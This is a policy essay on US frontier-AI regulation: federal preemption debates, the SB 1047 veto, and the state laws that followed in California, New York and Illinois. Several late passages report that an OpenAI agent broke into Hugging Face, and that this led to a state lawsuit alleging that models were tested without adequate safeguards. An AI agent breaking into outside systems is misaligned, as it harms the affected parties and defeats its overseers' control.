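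The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's. It covers catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the same three state frontier laws as its targets. Read literally, it would allow much of SB 1047. A state duty to take reasonable care, or to be able to shut a model down, doesn't clearly fall under any of the three subjects. A developer could argue that such a duty conflicts with the federal scheme, but would have to persuade a court. The June draft would have preempted both duties for three years. Thierer asked Congress in his testimony to preempt state regulation of frontier models generally, so the newer bill does less than he wanted.

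### How large the patchwork was

Thierer's main evidence for a regulatory patchwork is the number of bills. He counted over 700 federal and state proposals in May 2024, then 762 state measures that October. By September 2025 his count was "more than 1,000", including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Most bills die, so these counts measure legislators' interest in AI rather than what companies had to comply with. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, about a tenth of Thierer's total. Many state AI laws also deal with matters unrelated to training a model, such as deepfakes or how state agencies use AI.

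The number is far smaller for frontier developers. Bullock lists three state frontier safety laws and describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. Their deadlines for reporting a serious incident differ, for example: New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can meet all three deadlines by reporting incidents that pose such a risk within 24 hours and the rest within 72, so the differences create extra work but don't make the laws incompatible on this point.

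A few other state laws also apply to developers. Roll Call mentions two in California, one on disclosing training data and another on watermarks. The patchwork argument is more convincing for rules on hiring, lending and similar decisions. Thierer points to differing definitions of "high risk" AI and of a "consequential decision", and a national employer really could have trouble with those. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's law on such systems, asked Congress to preempt it. But these rules govern uses of AI, which Thierer would leave mostly to the states. He resolves this by letting states punish discrimination after it happens but not require audits beforehand. That is reasonable, but it rests on a preference for acting after the harm and has little to do with how many states there are.

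Two complaints in the testimony are also in tension. Thierer warns of a "regulatory cacophony" of conflicting policies, but he also warns that one or two large states will set the rule for everyone. If every developer follows California, the country has a single standard, and the objection becomes that voters in the other 49 states had no say in it. That objection is fair, but it is separate from the complaint about conflicting policies. It also fits the frontier laws better, because they closely resemble each other.

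### Preemption without protection

Critics of the 2025 moratorium said it would remove state safeguards and put nothing in their place. The Carnegie Endowment made a related case in September 2025. It found that the feared conflict between state laws had not appeared, and that Congress rarely preempts state laws without replacing them.

Frazier and Thierer had already answered the charge in their guide to the moratorium, arguing that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law would have stayed in force. They added that in the 1990s Congress preempted state telecommunications rules and internet taxes without creating a new regime to replace them. The tax law supports their point, but the telecommunications example is weaker because the Federal Communications Commission already had decades of authority over the industry. Their other examples, such as aviation and drug safety,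 have strong federal safety regulators, while no comparable agency supervised frontier models in 2025.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft met part of this objection by offering federal duties in exchange. But Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the present minimum into a maximum while the technology was still changing fast. The three-year limit was an answer to that worry, but three years is a long time at the current pace of AI, and the FRONTIER Act's section on state law has no time limit.

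Bullock's criticism is the most useful because he wants much of what Thierer wants. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written. He objected to the phrase "specifically regulating the development", which no existing preemption law uses. He thought a court would probably read it as reaching well beyond the three frontier laws. It could cover a chatbot rule, for instance, if complying meant changing how a company trains its model. Bullock would accept preemption limited to the laws Congress was replacing, and he expected most of the AI safety community to support that or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act moved a long way toward that limit.

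LawAI has also argued that Congress should wait until real conflicts arise and then preempt narrowly. Thierer would reply that by then companies will have paid to comply with laws that Congress later removes, and that investors may already have been put off. He told the subcommittee not to wait even for the courts. His argument seems right for rules that are expensive to undo, such as a change to how a company trains its models. It is less convincing for publishing a safety framework, which the largest developers can do cheaply and would have to do under the federal bill anyway.

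### Thierer in 2026, and the new Congress

Thierer's articles in 2026 show that he won't support every deal that includes preemption. In June the press reported that the White House was considering a deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption. The bills included the Kids Online Safety Act and a requirement for app stores to verify users' ages. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow called it "a bad deal". They expected "Swiss cheese" preemption that would leave existing state rules in place, along with new federal rules that would violate the First Amendment. Thierer had feared much the same outcome in January 2024.

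By September he was opposing a federal bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman warned that people in politics and the press were now openly discussing many of Sanders's ideas.

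The warning raises a difficulty for his own plan. Once Congress has taken frontier models away from the states and built an agency to oversee them, a later majority can use that agency for something much closer to what Sanders wants, and companies can't escape a bad national rule by moving to another state. Congress has this power even if it doesn't preempt the states now, as Thierer could reply, but expanding an agency that already has staff and legal authority is easier than creating one.

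Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. The day after the vote, in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that they would prefer investigations to working with the White House and were unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected the patchwork of state AI laws to keep growing, and listed chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing, robotics and limits on data centres as areas of activity. His list doesn't include frontier model safety, the subject of SB 1047.

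Others were more hopeful about a federal law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw a chance for light regulation, because the new members wanted to act on AI but the president, who preferred a light touch, could veto any bill. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thought a federal standard was possible, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

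The FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party, is an obvious candidate. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. If it hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

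## How the bill's supporters explained the veto, and what states did next

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. Thierer took the message mostly at face value and quoted it to support his own case, but most of the bill's supporters who wrote about the veto suspected that Newsom had other reasons.

### Why supporters thought the bill failed

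In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the veto message almost line by line. He thinks at least one of three things explains the veto: Newsom worried about the bill's effect on industry, companies lobbied him successfully, or he was thinking about running for president. Mowshowitz doesn't believe that Newsom found the bill too narrow. He says Newsom would have been more likely to veto a version that covered small models, and only weeks earlier Newsom had been warning of the bill's "chilling effect". But Mowshowitz believes that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI, which worried Mowshowitz more than the excuses for the veto.

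Scott Alexander's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters and blames donors for the veto. His main suspect is Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who helped rally the technology industry against the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to help defeat it. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, though Alexander admits that he doesn't fully understand why. The evidence is circumstantial, since Conway's support gave Newsom a reason to do him a favour but doesn't show that Newsom vetoed the bill for that reason.

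The three groups that sponsored the bill responded together in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Only Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action offered a cause, saying the veto showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group, promised to keep fighting.

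Senator Scott Wiener didn't name a cause for the veto either, perhaps because he would need Newsom's signature on his next bill. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that the veto message faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to amend the bill. The timing is a better reason to doubt the veto message than the stories about donors, since a governor who wanted a broader bill had months to ask for one. Still, Wiener was glad that Newsom accepted the risks as real, and he planned to work with the governor's new advisory group.

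### Where they differ from Thierer

| | Cause of the veto | What the bill would have done | Who should regulate | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Newsom saw the danger to innovation | Crippled American AI and added a bureaucracy | Existing agencies and courts; Washington for frontier models | The debate moves to Congress |
| Mowshowitz | Industry worries, lobbying or ambition | Made the largest developers publish a safety plan and follow it | Government, through rules on frontier models | Use-based rules that are worse for everyone |
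| Alexander | Donors and allies | Made AI companies take some steps against catastrophe | California, through rules on developers | Victory within a few years, perhaps with help from the left |
| Sponsors | The industry's influence, according to Olle | Required safety testing and safeguards | California | Another attempt at a law |
| Wiener | None given | Replaced voluntary promises with binding rules | California, while Congress does nothing | Work with Newsom's advisory group |

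Alexander tried to measure one of the disputed facts, the bill's cost, by looking at the share prices of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft after the veto. They rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the NASDAQ index. The bill had a 33% chance of becoming law on prediction markets before the veto, so the veto should have raised these prices by about a third of the damage investors expected from the bill. Mowshowitz adds that share prices barely moved on 17 September either, when the bill's odds fell from 46% to 20%.

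The test is clever, but it can only detect large effects. If investors had expected the bill to cut a company's value by 3%, the veto should have raised its share price by about 1%, which Nvidia's ordinary daily price swings could easily hide. Mowshowitz also mentions that a threat to the supply of quartz for chipmaking made that day's prices harder to interpret. The prices are hard to reconcile with Thierer's claim that the bill's approach would have crippled American AI. They are consistent with a moderate cost, and with real harm to small developers of open models, who contribute little to these companies' value.

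The two sides also disagree about whether rules on how AI is used could prevent a catastrophe. Alexander imagines Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda fine-tunes for terrorism. A rule on the final application would then apply to al-Qaeda, which would probably ignore it.

Nobody in the table gives a numerical probability of catastrophe. Calvin said that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", and Mowshowitz fears systems smarter than people that nobody can control. Thierer called the harms hypothetical. They also differ in their values. Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology, while the supporters would accept some definite drawbacks now to reduce a risk they can't measure.

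Thierer and Mowshowitz, at least, are closer in values than they appear. Mowshowitz describes the people worried about AI catastrophe as mostly techno-optimists, and he refuses to back destructive bills. Both men also dread European-style laws that impose a long list of duties on anyone who deploys AI. Mowshowitz thought that rejecting a narrow bill on frontier models made such laws more likely, while Thierer treated both kinds of law as the same mistake.

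Supporters disagreed about which allies to seek. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, urged them not to join forces with unions and campaigners against disinformation. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. Mowshowitz agreed with him "110%". Alexander was less convinced, writing that the bill's authors had already weakened it a good deal and the industry had ignored the concessions, so Ball needed to show that a weaker bill would win anyone over.

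### California's SB 53

Ball's suggestion was close to what happened. Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and an attempt to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's advisory group.

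SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* adds that before developers deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and risk assessment results. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects whistleblowers.

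SB 53 leaves out much of SB 1047. It has no general duty to take reasonable care and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, as the committee pointed out in its analysis of an earlier draft. That draft included yearly outside audits, but the final law doesn't. SB 53 also omits the checks on customers of large computing clusters. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's heaviest fines rose with the cost of training the model.

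SB 53 is the best evidence available on whether Newsom meant his main objection. It keeps the computing threshold he had criticised and adds a revenue test, so a small firm with a dangerous specialised model has no duties under it, and even a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model avoids the main duties if it has little revenue. Newsom nevertheless called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Perhaps the advisory group changed his mind, or he thought a narrow threshold mattered less in a law about disclosure. But the supporters were probably right that SB 1047's narrowness wasn't the real problem. They were less fair about his promise to find something better, which Alexander had compared to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer, because the advisory group produced the basis for a law within a year.

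### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. They removed the ban on risky releases, and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes them as bringing the act closer to California's law. The act, which takes effect in 2027, now mostly requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to report incidents. It lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

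Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the California model but restores an important part of SB 1047, a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, because a company can do a lot with a model before any customer sees it.

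Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden. So in December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force. Skadden describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. Dunne's description seems more accurate for frontier developers.

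Some supporters of stronger regulation thought disclosure was not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that New York's original bill was better because it would have let the state act against a company with unreasonable safeguards. Stanford Law School's article similarly objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work.

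### What became of Colorado's law

In May 2024, four months before the SB 1047 veto, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, a bill on discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems in consequential decisions. Companies would have to use reasonable care, write risk management plans and assess the impact of their systems. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* said there was "little doubt" that other states would copy it.

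Many legislators tried to pass laws like Colorado's, but R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* reported in August 2025 that Virginia's governor had vetoed one such bill and that Texas and Connecticut had scaled theirs back. Colorado's attorney general called the state's law "problematic", and legislators voted that summer to delay it past its planned start in February 2026. By May 2026 the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions described Colorado's rules as a disclosure regime for automated decisions, with duties starting in January 2027, so the original version apparently never took effect.

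### How the forecasts turned out

The supporters came back, as they had said they would. Alexander had predicted a policy victory the next year "or if not next year, the year after", and the first came in 2025. But he underestimated what a weaker bill could achieve. Together, the three state laws contain every piece that Ball listed, and some former opponents did change their positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, but both it and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. In August 2026, OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). By then OpenAI's own agent had broken into Hugging Face, so Ball's strategy doesn't fully explain the company's shift.

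Mowshowitz had warned that "something far worse" might fill the void left by the veto. The frontier-model rules that followed were considerably lighter than SB 1047. He was more accurate about use-based rules, which did multiply. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which Thierer wrote in early 2026 with Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, reports more than 1,500 state AI bills and complains of separate patchworks for chatbots and algorithmic pricing. The veto probably did not cause this. Newsom was already signing bills on particular uses in the month he rejected SB 1047, and he would probably have continued anyway.

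Thierer's side was wrong about which state's law others would copy. Colorado's approach inspired many bills but lost ground even in Colorado, while California's frontier law spread to two more large states within ten months. Thierer correctly expected the debate to move to Washington, but the federal government hasn't led. Congress has passed no frontier law, and in October 2026 Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described companies starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework set out by President Trump.

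The federal proposals have also borrowed from the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Thierer would welcome the preemption, but the federal law would depend on the state experiments that he wanted to prevent.

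### What Thierer's side said about SB 53

Thierer has said little by name about SB 53, California's frontier AI law. When he testified to Congress eleven days before Newsom signed the bill, he asked lawmakers to preempt state rules on frontier models in general. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, from late 2025, he and Frazier attack California's rules on pricing, employment and chatbots but don't mention SB 53.

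The R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* is more direct, calling SB 53 "scaled-back but still problematic" and saying it gives state agencies "broad authority to unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe". That last claim is wrong, because the law makes developers publish their own assessments and gives no agency the power to approve a product. *AI Policy Contagion* makes a better argument, Thierer's earlier one about federal officials' access to classified information. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*, a joint project with R Street, ranks Colorado's law as the worst state AI policy and New York's RAISE Act as the seventh worst.

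Neil Chilson, Thierer's co-author in 2024, points out in his newsletter Out of Control (*More on SB 53*) that SB 53's whistleblower rules cover frontier developers of every size and let employees get a quick injunction on fairly weak evidence. A company might then struggle to lay off anyone who had raised a safety concern, whatever its reasons for the layoff.

Other free-market writers like the law. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for leaving room to experiment while giving the state useful data. John Bailey compares all three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which is generally skeptical of regulation. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using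 It?* (2026), also from AEI, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much, so the dispute over whether to regulate models or uses continues.

### Costs and safety effects so far

There is very little evidence on what SB 53 costs. In his testimony, Thierer cited *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), which is about AB 1018, a separate bill on automated decisions. Rinehart asked four language models to estimate compliance costs and got $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, with a lot of uncertainty. Even if the top figure applied to SB 53, it would come to $600,000 a year, or 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* includes two statements about the bill's burden, neither of which is a measurement. Anthropic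 said SB 53 would simply formalise what it and other developers already did, while a trade group's analyst called the bill a "compliance minefield".

Evidence on safety is not much better. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the law a year after it passed. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the report behind SB 53, so they start out sympathetic. They value the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to check companies' claims.

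The Hugging Face break-in shows why, because SB 53 counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the hack caused neither. SB 1047's reporting rule fitted this kind of event better. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites other assessments that state laws may be poorly equipped for such cases. OpenAI disclosed the incident to European regulators, but the article finds important gaps in the European rules too.

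SB 53 has at least given outsiders public commitments to compare AI companies' releases with. In September 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project said OpenAI might have broken the law by failing to publish promised risk assessments, including on loss of control, for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the Hugging Face incident, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September and sued the company in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. The state also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new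 lawsuit* (2026).

Public nuisance and deception law are much older than SB 53, so the case gives some support to Thierer's claim that existing law can apply to AI developers. But he may not welcome the example, because nuisance is a notoriously flexible doctrine and his learning period moratorium would have had Congress block open-ended liability for algorithms.
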